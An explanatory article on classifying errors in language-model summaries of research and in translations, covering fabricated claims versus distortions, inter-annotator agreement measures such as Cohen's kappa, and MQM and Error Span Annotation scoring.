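# Telling fabrication from distortion in AI summaries of research

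## What can be wrong in a model's summary of research

A language model's summary of a paper can be wrong in several ways. It may contain a result that the paper never reported, or reverse one that it did. It may turn a tentative finding into a recommendation, or omit the words that limited a finding to certain patients or a certain length of time. These errors call for different checks. A reader can identify an invented result by searching the paper and not finding it. But if the summary has dropped a qualifier, the reader will find a passage that seems to support the summary and may stop before reaching the qualifier.

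To count such errors, evaluators compare the summary with its source, the paper or papers it should report. An annotator (a person or another model) splits the summary into claims, the smallest statements that can each be checked against the source on their own. When a claim fails the check, the annotator marks the error span (the wrong text) and records the error's type (how it departs from the source). Severity, which is judged separately, is how much the error could change what a reader believes or does.

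### A constructed example

In an imaginary trial, 240 adults over 65 with type 2 diabetes took either drug X or a placebo. At 26 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, was 0.4 percentage points lower on drug X than on placebo. The investigators found no difference in hospital admissions, but the trial was too small to show one, and they asked for a longer trial. A model's summary of their paper, also imaginary, has six sentences.

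| | Sentence in the summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HbA1c was 0.4 points lower on drug X than on placebo. | Correct |
| 2 | Drug X lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. | Dropped qualifier |
| 3 | It has no effect on hospital admissions. | Misreading |
| 4 | Doctors should prescribe it to older patients. | Overstated finding |
| 5 | Patients on it had fewer strokes. | Fabricated claim |
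| 6 | The trial ran from 2019 to 2021. | Fabricated claim |

Sentences 5 and 6 are fabricated claims, meaning that nothing in the source corresponds to them. The paper contains no dates and nothing about strokes. Although both errors are fabrications, the one about strokes is far more serious, because a doctor might choose a drug that seems to prevent strokes, while hardly anybody will act on the years in which a trial ran.

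Sentences 2, 3 and 4 do have counterparts in the paper, but they change the meaning. Errors of this sort are distortions.

Sentence 3 is a misreading, a distortion that changes what the researchers found, such as the direction, size or meaning of a result. The trial had too few patients to settle whether admissions changed, so its result is compatible with a benefit, a harm or no effect. Sentence 3 presents this uncertain result as a finding of "no effect". The paper contains no such finding that the sentence could exaggerate, though some annotators would prefer to call this an overstatement because the sentence is also more certain than the paper.

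Sentence 4 is an overstated finding. It reports the blood-sugar result correctly but adds a recommendation to prescribe the treatment, whereas the investigators asked for another trial. Adding certainty or a causal link to a result would also count as overstatement.

Sentence 2 has a dropped qualifier, a distortion that leaves out words limiting the finding, such as the population, the duration or a hedge. The trial covered people over 65 for 26 weeks, but the sentence applies the finding to everyone with type 2 diabetes, with no time limit. Sentence 1 also leaves out the age and duration, but it passes because it reports in the past tense what happened in one trial, whereas sentence 2 makes a general statement in the present tense. A strict annotator might mark both sentences as distorted.

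Dropped qualifiers and overstated findings both make a claim too strong, and annotators will confuse them. They can usually tell the two apart by trying to correct the sentence. Restoring the source's qualifier corrects sentence 2, but sentence 4 overstates the finding and can only be corrected by removing "should prescribe".

The summary also omits the request for a longer trial. An omission leaves out a whole finding or caveat without altering any claim the summary does make. There is no error span to mark in the summary, so an annotator can find an omission only by going through the source and checking what the summary left out.

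### Why "hallucination" hides these differences

Most of these errors are usually called "hallucinations", but researchers disagree on what the word means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Most of the papers reported a single error rate that didn't separate types of error. For the drug X summary, that rate would be five sentences out of six, with the invented strokes and the invented dates counted equally.

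Definitions of hallucination tend to be broad. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucinations, applies the term to output that seems credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context, then divides it into 11 fine-grained categories. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, sorts the studies it covers into five types, including irrelevant answers and breaches of ethical norms. It concludes that no pooled hallucination rate is defensible, because the studies use incompatible definitions, prompts and domains. Two published rates may therefore measure almost entirely different things.

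Kim and colleagues propose a stricter vocabulary. They reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that a model gives without expressing doubt, and they classify these by asking the same question again in about ten other wordings. The error is a "semantic illusion" if any of the wordings produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does. This division helps people who want to fix the model, since Kim and colleagues found that existing remedies work far better on semantic illusions. It is less useful to someone checking a summary against a paper, because the stroke sentence could be either kind of error and the paper would still contain nothing about strokes.

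The choice of word can also imply a motive. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication" to "hallucination". Others favour "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory with no intent to deceive. In cases of research misconduct, "fabrication" is an accusation that someone made up data. Calling a claim in a model's summary "fabricated" means only that the claim has no counterpart in the source.

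### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

An older scheme divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems that compress a BBC news article into one sentence. They called an error intrinsic when the system misused material from the article, and extrinsic when it added material that a reader could not infer from the article. One article named Sadiq Khan as a likely rival in the coming London mayoral election, and a summary that called him a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic error. Another summary gave a candidate the first name "Nigel", an extrinsic error, because the name appears nowhere in the article.

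Later definitions narrowed the first term and broadened the second. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), a survey of specialised summarisation, defines intrinsic errors as those that contradict the source and extrinsic errors as those that cannot be verified from it. If an article reports an earthquake in 2020, a summary that dates it to 2015 makes an intrinsic error, and one that adds a flood makes an extrinsic error. The error about Khan in the mayoral race example is intrinsic under the original definition, because the system built it out of the article's own words. It seems to be extrinsic under the later one, because the article neither states nor denies that Khan was once mayor. RAGTruth, a later collection of annotated model outputs, keeps a version of this split and adds a second one between evident and subtle errors.

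The split is too coarse for summaries of research in either wording. Under the later definitions, sentences 4, 5 and 6 of the drug X summary are all extrinsic, because the paper neither contains nor contradicts a recommendation to prescribe, a drop in strokes or a start date of 2019. Sentence 2 leaves out that the trial was in people over 65, so it doesn't contradict the trial but is hardly foreign to it either. Dropped qualifiers like this are errors of scope, which have no natural place in a scheme that sorts errors only into contradicted and absent.

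### Faithfulness and truth

Whether a claim matches the source and whether it is true are separate questions. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses the common names "faithfulness" for adherence to the input and "factuality" for correctness in absolute terms. Sentence 6 would still be a fabricated claim even if the drug X trial really ran from 2019 to 2021, which a trial registry could confirm. Sentence 1 is faithful, but it would be false about the drug if the laboratory had mixed up its samples.

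In a 2020 study of BBC articles, three annotators judged one-sentence summaries of 500 articles, written by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists. By the study's definition, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists'. The journalists' rate was high because they wrote their sentences as introductions and included true background that the article itself did not repeat. The overall hallucination rate therefore does not separate the journalists from the systems, but the rate of intrinsic errors does. These errors affected 7% of the journalists' summaries and 17 to 20% of the systems'.

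Maynez and colleagues concluded that additions are acceptable if they are true and make the summary better. One system had added the year 2016 to its sentence on the mayoral race, correctly, although the article did not give the year. For news this is a reasonable position, although it excused little in practice at the time: over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. (The systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the rates are history.)

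Excusing an unsupported claim because it is true works poorly for research, since someone who reads a summary of a trial takes each claim in it as something the trial showed. Even if a different trial established that drug X prevents strokes, sentence 5 still credits this trial with a result it never tested for, and a reader who is adding up the evidence will count the same finding twice. Truth is also harder to check. The annotators of the BBC summaries had to consult Wikipedia and Google Search to judge it, whereas an annotator can judge faithfulness from the source alone. Truth is therefore not part of the definition of a fabricated claim, but it does affect how severe the error is, because a false addition can do harm that a true one cannot.

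### Would two annotators say the same?

Definitions are of little use if annotators apply them differently, and early results were discouraging. In *Truth or Error?*, Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020) built a typology of errors from the output of four systems that summarised news. It classified errors both by how the wording went wrong and by what happened to the meaning. (Their "omission" means copying a sentence without some necessary words, which is closer to a dropped qualifier than to an omission as defined above.) The three then independently annotated summaries of 30 articles. Their agreement was 0.44 for meaning and 0.46 for wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

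When the three annotators disagreed, it was usually about whether a sentence contained an error at all, and seldom about which category the error belonged to. At least one annotator overlooked 14 misleading sentences. In one of these, the article described a childcare company as a nationally acclaimed provider, but the summary applied that description to a woman who managed one of the company's centres. The summary's sentence reads well, and two of the three annotators missed the error.

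The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is percent agreement, the share of claims to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Two people who choose between two labels at random will agree half the time, and chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give the example of a label that fits 95% of items. Two annotators who use it at that rate without looking at the items will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

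Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved and divides it by the agreement beyond chance that was there to achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. For each label, the share of claims to which the first annotator gave it is multiplied by the share to which the second did, and chance agreement is the sum of these products.

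Two hypothetical cases show how much this matters when errors are rare. In each, annotators A and B label 100 claims as "error" or "sound".

| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "error" | 2 | 46 |
| Both say "sound" | 90 | 46 |
| Only A says "error" | 4 | 4 |
| Only B says "error" | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 0.887 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
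| Positive agreement | 0.33 | 0.92 |

When two annotators disagree on 8 of 100 claims, their kappa depends on how common errors are. If errors are rare and each annotator calls 6 claims errors and 94 sound, chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. If errors are common and each annotator splits the claims evenly, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

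Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it is common in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary eye specialists who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether the animals should breed. The specialists agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but both answered "no" for only one of those, and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the figures so that the specialists agreed on "yes" for 27 dogs and "no" for 26, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can even be negative. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11.

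Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified despite the 92% agreement, and for error annotation they are right, because the job is to find the errors. In the rare-error case, a third annotator who called every claim sound without reading any would agree with A on 94 claims out of 100, which is more than B does, but would get a kappa of zero. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) has a real example with three language models as annotators. They agreed most of the time on one rare label because all three almost always withheld it, but kappa was low because they did not agree on which answers deserved it.

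Positive agreement has a plain meaning, which kappa lacks. It is twice the number of joint "error" labels, divided by that doubled number plus all the disagreements. This gives 4 / (4 + 8) = 0.33 when errors are rare and 92 / (92 + 8) = 0.92 when they are common. Because A and B flag equally many claims in these examples, when one annotator flags a claim, the other also flags it one time in three in the rare-error case and more than nine times in ten in the common-error case. The same formula for the "sound" label gives 0.96 in the rare-error case, so the annotators agree much more on which claims are sound than on which contain errors.

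Positive agreement does not make up for a low kappa, although researchers sometimes report it for that purpose. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026) had four annotators label 958 claims about climate change with the disinformation narratives they contained. Most narratives were rare, so they also reported positive agreement, on the grounds that kappa can be misleadingly low for rare labels. For the most frequent narrative, that warming is a natural cycle, kappa was 0.56 and positive agreement was 0.58. For the narrative that the climate movement is alarmist, they were 0.21 and 0.22. The two measures differed substantially only for the very common label "no disinformation", at 0.72 and 0.92. Algebra from Artstein and Poesio explains the pattern. When two annotators use a label equally often, kappa equals positive agreement minus the share of claims left unlabelled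 by one annotator that the other labels. When the label marks a rare error, that share is small. For example, if positive agreement is 0.33 and the share is 0.04, kappa is 0.29.

The standard for an acceptable kappa is a matter of convention. Computational linguists have mostly treated values above 0.8 as good and those between 0.67 and 0.8 as allowing tentative conclusions, while a scale popular in medicine calls 0.41 to 0.6 "moderate". The 0.44 of Lux and colleagues is therefore moderate on the medical scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under the linguists' rule. Kappa also depends on what is in the sample, which such thresholds don't take into account. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compares four systems that read company filings. Changing the rule for which documents counted raised kappa for every pair of systems and lowered a rival coefficient, Gwet's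 AC1, for every pair. Padding a sample with obviously sound claims will shift kappa in much the same way.

### Partial disagreement and rankings

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. Yet two annotators who call sentence 4 an overstated finding and a dropped qualifier are closer together than two of whom one calls it sound. Weighted kappa lets the evaluator set a distance between each pair of labels, and compares the average distance the annotators produced with the average that chance would produce:

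weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators assign one of three labels to each of 100 utterances and differ on 12. Six of the differences count in full and six count half, so observed disagreement is (6 + 3) / 100 = 0.09. Chance disagreement is 0.49, and weighted kappa is 0.82, compared with 0.80 without weights. Someone has to choose the distances between labels, and different choices give different values for the same annotations.

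Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa and also accepts distances between labels. It estimates chance agreement from all annotators' labels pooled together, while kappa uses each annotator's label frequencies separately. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it is more convenient for large projects in which nobody annotates everything. For two annotators with similar label frequencies, the two measures give nearly the same result. Alpha for the two cases of 100 claims is again 0.29 and 0.84.

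Kendall's tau measures how closely two annotators agree on the order of a set of summaries from best to worst. It counts the pairs of summaries that both annotators order the same way, subtracts the pairs they order in opposite ways, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If A ranks four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and B ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Tau suits comparisons of an automatic score with human judgement, where often only the order of the systems matters. But it doesn't reflect differences in leniency, so tau is still 1 if B finds twice as many errors as A in every summary.

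### Agreement is not correctness

None of these statistics measures whether the labels are right. Kowalska and colleagues point out that two examiners who misread the grading guidelines in the same way will have a high kappa. The risk is greater when the annotators are language models, which may make the same mistakes. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* argues that a better statistic would not solve the problem. Suppose that a document states a threshold and all four systems miss it. Their outputs are identical to those for a document that states no threshold and that all four read correctly. No coefficient computed from the outputs alone can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check the document.

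## Translation: the MQM error typology

People who check translations also compare a text with its source. Many of them use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a list of error types with a method for turning marked errors into a score. MQM began in QTLaunchPad, an EU-funded research project, and the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has used it to judge translation systems since 2021.

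MQM's founders wanted evaluations to be more consistent than reviewers' overall impressions. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014) wrote in *MQM* that reviewers' verdicts were often "subjective statements of taste" and that reviewers could disagree dramatically. An MQM evaluator has to point to each error and choose its type from a fixed list.

By 2018 the MQM list had more than 100 issue types, collected from existing systems of quality assessment. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types* (Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues, 2018) arranges them in a hierarchy with eight main branches. Two of these are accuracy, which concerns how the translation relates to its source, and fluency, which concerns whether the text is well formed in its own right. Others include terminology, style and local conventions for dates or addresses. No project needs the whole list, and the general advice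 is to check as few types as the purpose allows. An evaluator can check accuracy and fluency alone, or go down to subtypes as narrow as a mistranslated number.

### The accuracy branch

Accuracy in MQM is what summarization researchers call faithfulness. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) defines accuracy as correspondence between source and translation, not as truth.

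The branch has five types that matter for summaries. A mistranslation gives the source's content a different meaning. An over-translation is more specific than the source, and an under-translation is less specific. An addition has no counterpart in the source, and an omission is source content that the translation lacks. (The branch also covers text left in the original language and unsuitable matches from a store of earlier translations, which have no obvious equivalent in a summary.)

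Suppose a German hospital has a 500-word leaflet for patients taking a heart medicine, and the English translation contains one error of each type.

| Type | German leaflet, in literal English | Translation | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Take the tablet before breakfast. | Take the tablet after breakfast. | Major | 5 |
| Over-translation | Swallow it with some liquid. | Swallow it with some water. | Minor | 1 |
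| Under-translation | Avoid grapefruit juice. | Avoid fruit juice. | Minor | 1 |
| Addition | Store in a dry place. | Store in a dry, dark place. | Minor | 1 |
| Omission | Do not take the tablets if you are pregnant. | (missing) | Critical | 25 |

Mistranslation is the broadest of the five, with nine subtypes in the 2018 list. These include wrong numbers, dates, units and names, and "false friends", words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. An addition need not be made up. W3C's Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group, which publishes the list, gives the example of text from another translation pasted in by accident.

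The error types can overlap. The word "dark" in the leaflet is an addition, but an annotator could defend calling it an over-translation because it makes the storage advice more specific. Researchers also use the labels loosely. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) say that a system "overtranslates" when it renders "tomb raider", from the name of a video game, with a German compound for someone who raids graves. Under the 2018 list, this looks more like a mistranslation, which has a subtype for words that should have stayed in the original language.

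### Type and severity

MQM also keeps type and severity apart. W3C's *MQM Terminology* lists them as distinct attributes of an error, next to a third, its root cause. There are four levels of severity:

- **Neutral:** a change that the evaluator would merely prefer, or a fault for which the translator is not to blame.
- **Minor:** an error with limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
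- **Major:** an error that seriously affects any of these, or that stands in a prominent or important place.
- **Critical:** an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or that risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

Any type of error can occur at almost any severity level. Punctuation errors are usually trivial, but removing the comma from "Let's eat, grandma" makes grandma the object of "eat". Under an assessment scheme from Transius, a centre at the University of Geneva, a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and insignificant elsewhere.

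Data from professional annotators show the same independence on a larger scale. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected marks on translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. The annotators rated 27% of mistranslations as major in the German translations and 72% in the English ones, so classifying an error as a mistranslation gives little indication of its severity. Type still gives some indication, since 24% of accuracy errors in the German translations were major, compared with 2% of fluency errors.

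Some definitions of severity depend partly on the type of error. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, a study in which novice raters applied MQM, cites definitions by which minor errors have no negative effect on meaning, major errors do, and critical errors also affect how usable the product is. Read literally, these definitions allow almost no minor accuracy errors, because an accuracy error is a change of meaning. Freitag and colleagues also defined minor errors as causing no loss of meaning, yet their annotators rated nearly three quarters of the German mistranslations minor. The annotators presumably took "loss of meaning" to be the loss of something a reader would miss. Defining severity by the effect on the reader, as the four levels above mostly do, avoids the problem.

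### From marked errors to a score

Each level of severity has a multiplier. The defaults are 0 for neutral, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. Each type also has a weight, which is 1 unless the evaluator decides otherwise. The penalty total is a sum over all combinations of type and severity:

penalty total = sum of (number of errors × severity multiplier × type weight)

For the leaflet this is 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 25 = 33 points. Longer texts collect more points, so the total has to be put in proportion to the length, usually as points per 1,000 words of the source:

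normed penalty = penalty total × 1,000 / number of words

raw score = 100 − 100 × penalty total / number of words

The leaflet has 500 words, so its normed penalty is 66 and its raw score is 93.4.

Type weights let a client count some kinds of error more heavily than others. The publisher of a contract might give accuracy more weight than style, and an advertiser might do the opposite. In a worked table from the tutorial *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage (2025)*, two major errors of a type with weight 2 carry a penalty of 20 points, while ten minor errors of other types carry a penalty of 10. The annotator still judges type and severity separately, and the formula combines them afterwards.

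The multipliers are a convention, and organisations choose different ones. An earlier version of the MQM standard recommended 0, 1, 10 and 100. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) uses 50, 150 and 1,500 for minor, major and critical errors, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. A text with four minor errors therefore scores better than an equally long text with one major error under the default multipliers (4 penalty points against 5) but worse under the Parliament's (200 against 150).

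### What calibration changes

The leaflet omits a warning for pregnant women, yet its raw score of 93.4 out of 100 sounds good. Lommel and colleagues describe the raw score as the share of the text that is free of errors, but this is only loosely true, because the missing warning counts as much as 25 minor errors, however many words it had. Nearly all usable translations get raw scores close to 100, and the pass mark may be an awkward number such as 99.5 for legal texts or 97.2 for technical help.

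The MQM Council, a group of volunteers who maintain the framework, published a calibrated model in April 2024 to make scores easier to read. The client first decides how many penalty points per 1,000 words are acceptable, then picks a pass mark that feels natural, such as 85 or 90. A scaling factor links the two:

scaling factor = (100 − pass mark) / acceptable points per 1,000 words

calibrated score = 100 − normed penalty × scaling factor

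If the hospital accepts 10 points per 1,000 words and wants a pass mark of 85, the scaling factor is 15 / 10 = 1.5. The table gives the leaflet's scores before and after corrections.

| Version of the leaflet | Penalty total | Points per 1,000 words | Raw score (pass mark 99) | Calibrated score (pass mark 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five errors | 33 | 66 | 93.4 | 1 |
| Omission corrected | 8 | 16 | 98.4 | 76 |
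| Omission and mistranslation corrected | 3 | 6 | 99.4 | 91 |

Calibration doesn't change whether a translation passes, because both the raw and calibrated scores reach the pass mark exactly when the normed penalty is no higher than the acceptable number of points. It also doesn't change how texts rank, as long as they share the same tolerance. It does change the values of the scores, which lets different kinds of text share one pass mark. For example, a translation with 14 points per 1,000 words scores 58 and fails as a legal text, where 5 points are acceptable, but scores 92.5 and passes as technical help, where 28 are acceptable.

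Either kind of score can hide a dangerous error in a long text. If the leaflet had 5,000 words and the missing warning were its only error, the normed penalty would be 5 and the leaflet would pass. Many organisations therefore fail any translation with a critical error, whatever its score.

### Why short samples are unreliable

Chance has a large effect on the score of a short text. Suppose a translator makes an average of 10 minor errors per 1,000 words, scattered at random. A 250-word page contains 2.5 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 (the square root of 2.5). At one point per error, that scales to 10 points per 1,000 words, give or take 6. For a 3,400-word sample, the margin falls to 1.7 points. Real errors are not scattered at random, because one misunderstanding can cause several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

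If a translation is allowed 10 penalty points per 1,000 words, a 250-word page is allowed only 2.5, so a single major error fails it.

*Preliminary Stage*, another part of the MQM tutorial, therefore calls samples under 250 words unsuitable for this kind of scoring and recommends 500 to 5,000 words. Lommel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a stable rating required more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. The American Translators Association uses 250-word pages to certify translators, but it asks for two pages and has two reviewers mark each one.

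Very long texts pose a different problem because readers lose patience. One large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that a single major mistranslation should fail a one-page sample, but that a seven-page sample should fail at three or four rather than seven. Lommel and colleagues therefore propose an error tolerance for long texts that grows with the logarithm of their length.

A summary about as long as an abstract is at or below the lower limit. Its penalty score is weak evidence about the model that wrote it, although the individual errors are still worth finding. Comparing models requires scores from many summaries.

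### How Freitag and colleagues chose their weights

The best-known adaptation of MQM for research comes from Freitag and colleagues at Google. They took 1,418 English segments and 2,000 Chinese segments, each a sentence or a few long, from WMT's 2020 news test and collected ten translations of each, including two or three by people. Six professional translators worked on each language pair, and each segment was annotated by three of them, who could see the whole document.

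They dropped the critical level because what counts as critical depends on a text's purpose, and news translation in general has no single purpose. They also expected annotators to find the line between major and critical errors highly subjective, and the line between true errors and mere imperfections easier to draw.

To set the weights, they fixed a minor error at 1 point and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error. For each value they resampled the data and looked at how stable the ranking of the translation systems was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the power to tell systems apart. (The MQM standard recommended 10 at the time.)

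Their scheme has two exceptions. After a pilot run, they added a category called "non-translation" for a segment so garbled that an annotator cannot pick out individual errors. It carries a 25-point penalty, the same as the worst score for a legible segment, because annotators marked at most five errors per segment. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1 points, since such errors rarely affect meaning and software can easily correct them. Punctuation made up 20% of all marked errors in the German translations but contributed less than 2% of the machines' penalty points.

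Freitag and colleagues thus based the weight of 5 on a statistical analysis of rankings. They did not measure harm, so the weight is not evidence that a major error does five times the damage of a minor one. Anyone who grades summaries of clinical trials would need a new justification for using it.

MQM worked well for ranking translation systems. Crowd workers in WMT's own evaluation had ranked a professional human translation from Chinese last of nine, but MQM ranked it second of ten, behind only the other human translation. The systems date from 2020, so the gap between human and machine translation is out of date, but the results still show how much careful annotation can change a ranking. Counting only major errors, or only accuracy errors, produced almost the same ranking as the full score.

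### Error Span Annotation: severity without types

If major errors alone nearly reproduce the ranking, evaluators who only want a ranking might not need error types. Kocmi and colleagues tested this with Error Span Annotation (ESA). An ESA annotator marks each error span as minor or major, without naming its type, and then gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. The marking comes first so that the annotator has the errors in mind when choosing the score.

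The overall score also replaces the formula for adding up penalties. In machine translation research, evaluators usually sum the penalties in a segment without dividing by its length. Two major errors add 10 points, and if the same text appears twice in the segment, the total is 20, although the translation is no worse. Evaluators may also mark a fault in one phrase twice, for example when the wrong German verb also makes the auxiliary wrong.

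Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA with MQM on translations from English into German by 12 systems and one person. They used WMT's existing MQM annotations as the standard. ESA and a new round of MQM each put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as the standard. A typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, and ESA did not require MQM specialists, who cost about twice as much per hour.

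Two groups of ESA annotators also agreed more closely on segment scores than two groups of MQM annotators, with a Kendall's tau of 0.25 against 0.12. This comparison is biased towards ESA because the MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. When the same annotators repeated their work two months later, ESA had the lower tau (0.15 against 0.21), though it did better on other measures of consistency.

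ESA was worse than MQM at finding errors. When Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense", MQM annotators marked 76% of these insertions and ESA annotators marked 56%. Many ESA annotators evidently lowered the score without marking the cause. This doesn't harm a ranking of systems, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know which sentence of a summary is wrong. ESA also doesn't record error types, so it cannot distinguish a fabricated claim from a dropped qualifier.

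### How far professionals agree

Annotators differ most in how many errors they mark. Freitag and colleagues gave their six translators in each language pair similar amounts of work from every system, so their average penalties should have been similar. The harshest translator's average was 1.4 times the most lenient one's for German (2.45 against 1.69 points per segment) and 1.8 times for translations from Chinese (6.27 against 3.50). Some of this gap may come from the documents each translator received. The translators also used the error types differently. One of the six for German gave fewer points than average for accuracy and more for fluency, and used the label "awkward" more than others.

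Kocmi and colleagues found a much larger gap between two teams experienced with MQM. The MQM professionals they hired marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's annotators had marked 3.37 in the same translations. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the people, although the teams also used different software.

| What the two annotations share | Two teams | Same annotator, two months apart |
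|---|---|---|
| Overlapping error span | 50% | 29% |
| Overlapping span and same severity | 24% | 17% |
| Overlapping span and same type | 24% | 19% |
| All three | 10% | 12% |

WMT's annotators marked so much that their spans were bound to cover many of the other team's. The higher overlap between the teams therefore does not mean that annotators agree better with the other team than with themselves. When two spans overlapped, the teams agreed on severity about half the time and on type about as often, so neither judgement was clearly easier.

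#### A second look at existing marks

Many of these disagreements may be oversights. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MQM Re-Annotation* by having professional translators review existing error marks, which they could change, delete or add to. The marks came from the same translator, a colleague or one of two language models, and nobody told the translators which. The material was news from WMT's 2023 test, with 247 segments translated from Chinese into English by 16 systems and 100 from English into German by 13. The table gives the Chinese to English results as percentages of the original marks.

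| | Own marks | A colleague's marks | A model's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81% | 62% | 48% |
| Changed | 8% | 13% | 23% |
| Deleted | 11% | 25% | 29% |
| Newly added | 30% | 59% | 174% |

The German results were similar. Translators kept most of their own marks, but they also found many errors that they had missed the first time. This fits the finding of Lux and colleagues that annotators of news summaries mostly disagreed about whether a sentence contained an error at all. The models' annotations needed the most additions because people had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the models did. (The models were GPT-4 and a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro, both old by now.)

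The danger of a second pass is anchoring, in which a reviewer accepts an error mark because it is already there. To measure this, Riley and colleagues planted false marks in one document for each language pair. They labelled one or two words that none of the three original annotators had marked as a major error of a random type. On average, translators left 13% of the planted marks unchanged in the English translations and 25% in the German ones. A few people raised these averages considerably. The median translator kept 9% in English and 14% in German, but one translator working on German kept 79%. A project that uses second passes should therefore plant false marks and check each annotator's results, since an average would not identify such a person.

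Annotators also agreed more after a second pass. Riley and colleagues measured agreement on spans with F1, which for two annotators equals the positive agreement described earlier. They computed it character by character and gave half credit when the severities differed. When both sets of annotations had been through a second pass, F1 rose from 0.31–0.32 to 0.36–0.37 for the translations from Chinese and from 0.32–0.35 to 0.38–0.39 for German. Each comparison was between different people, so the rise didn't come from annotators agreeing with their own earlier marks.

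Riley and colleagues treat the rise in F1 as a gain in quality. Part of it could be chance agreement, which F1 does not correct for. If two annotators each marked a random 10% of the characters, their F1 would be about 0.10, and at 20% it would be about 0.20. Second passes add marks, so they would raise F1 somewhat even if the new marks were worthless. Extra marks alone do not easily explain the improvement in a separate measure of how often annotators agree on which of two translations is better. That measure rose from about 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese and from about 0.57 to 0.65 for German.

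Translators who started from a model's marks also agreed more closely with the twice-checked human annotations than those who started without any, apart from one tie. They took 12% less time for Chinese and 2% less for German.

#### People and models compared

Lommel and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models could not be trusted to annotate errors, since a model that misses factual errors when it writes will also miss them when it checks. A much larger comparison from Apple, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), has since shown that the models are unreliable, but that people are not much more reliable. The researchers gave four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) nearly the same instructions as professional annotators. The models annotated WMT's 2023 data in two language pairs,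 which had three rounds of human annotation, and web pages in 70 language pairs, which had two.

The table shows F1 between people and, for comparison, between people and the best of the four models on each row. Spans match if they share at least one character. For severity and type, the labels must also match.

| | WMT 2023: two people | WMT 2023: best model and a person | 70 language pairs: two people | 70 language pairs: best model and a person |
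|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error span | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Span marked as major | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Span marked as minor | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

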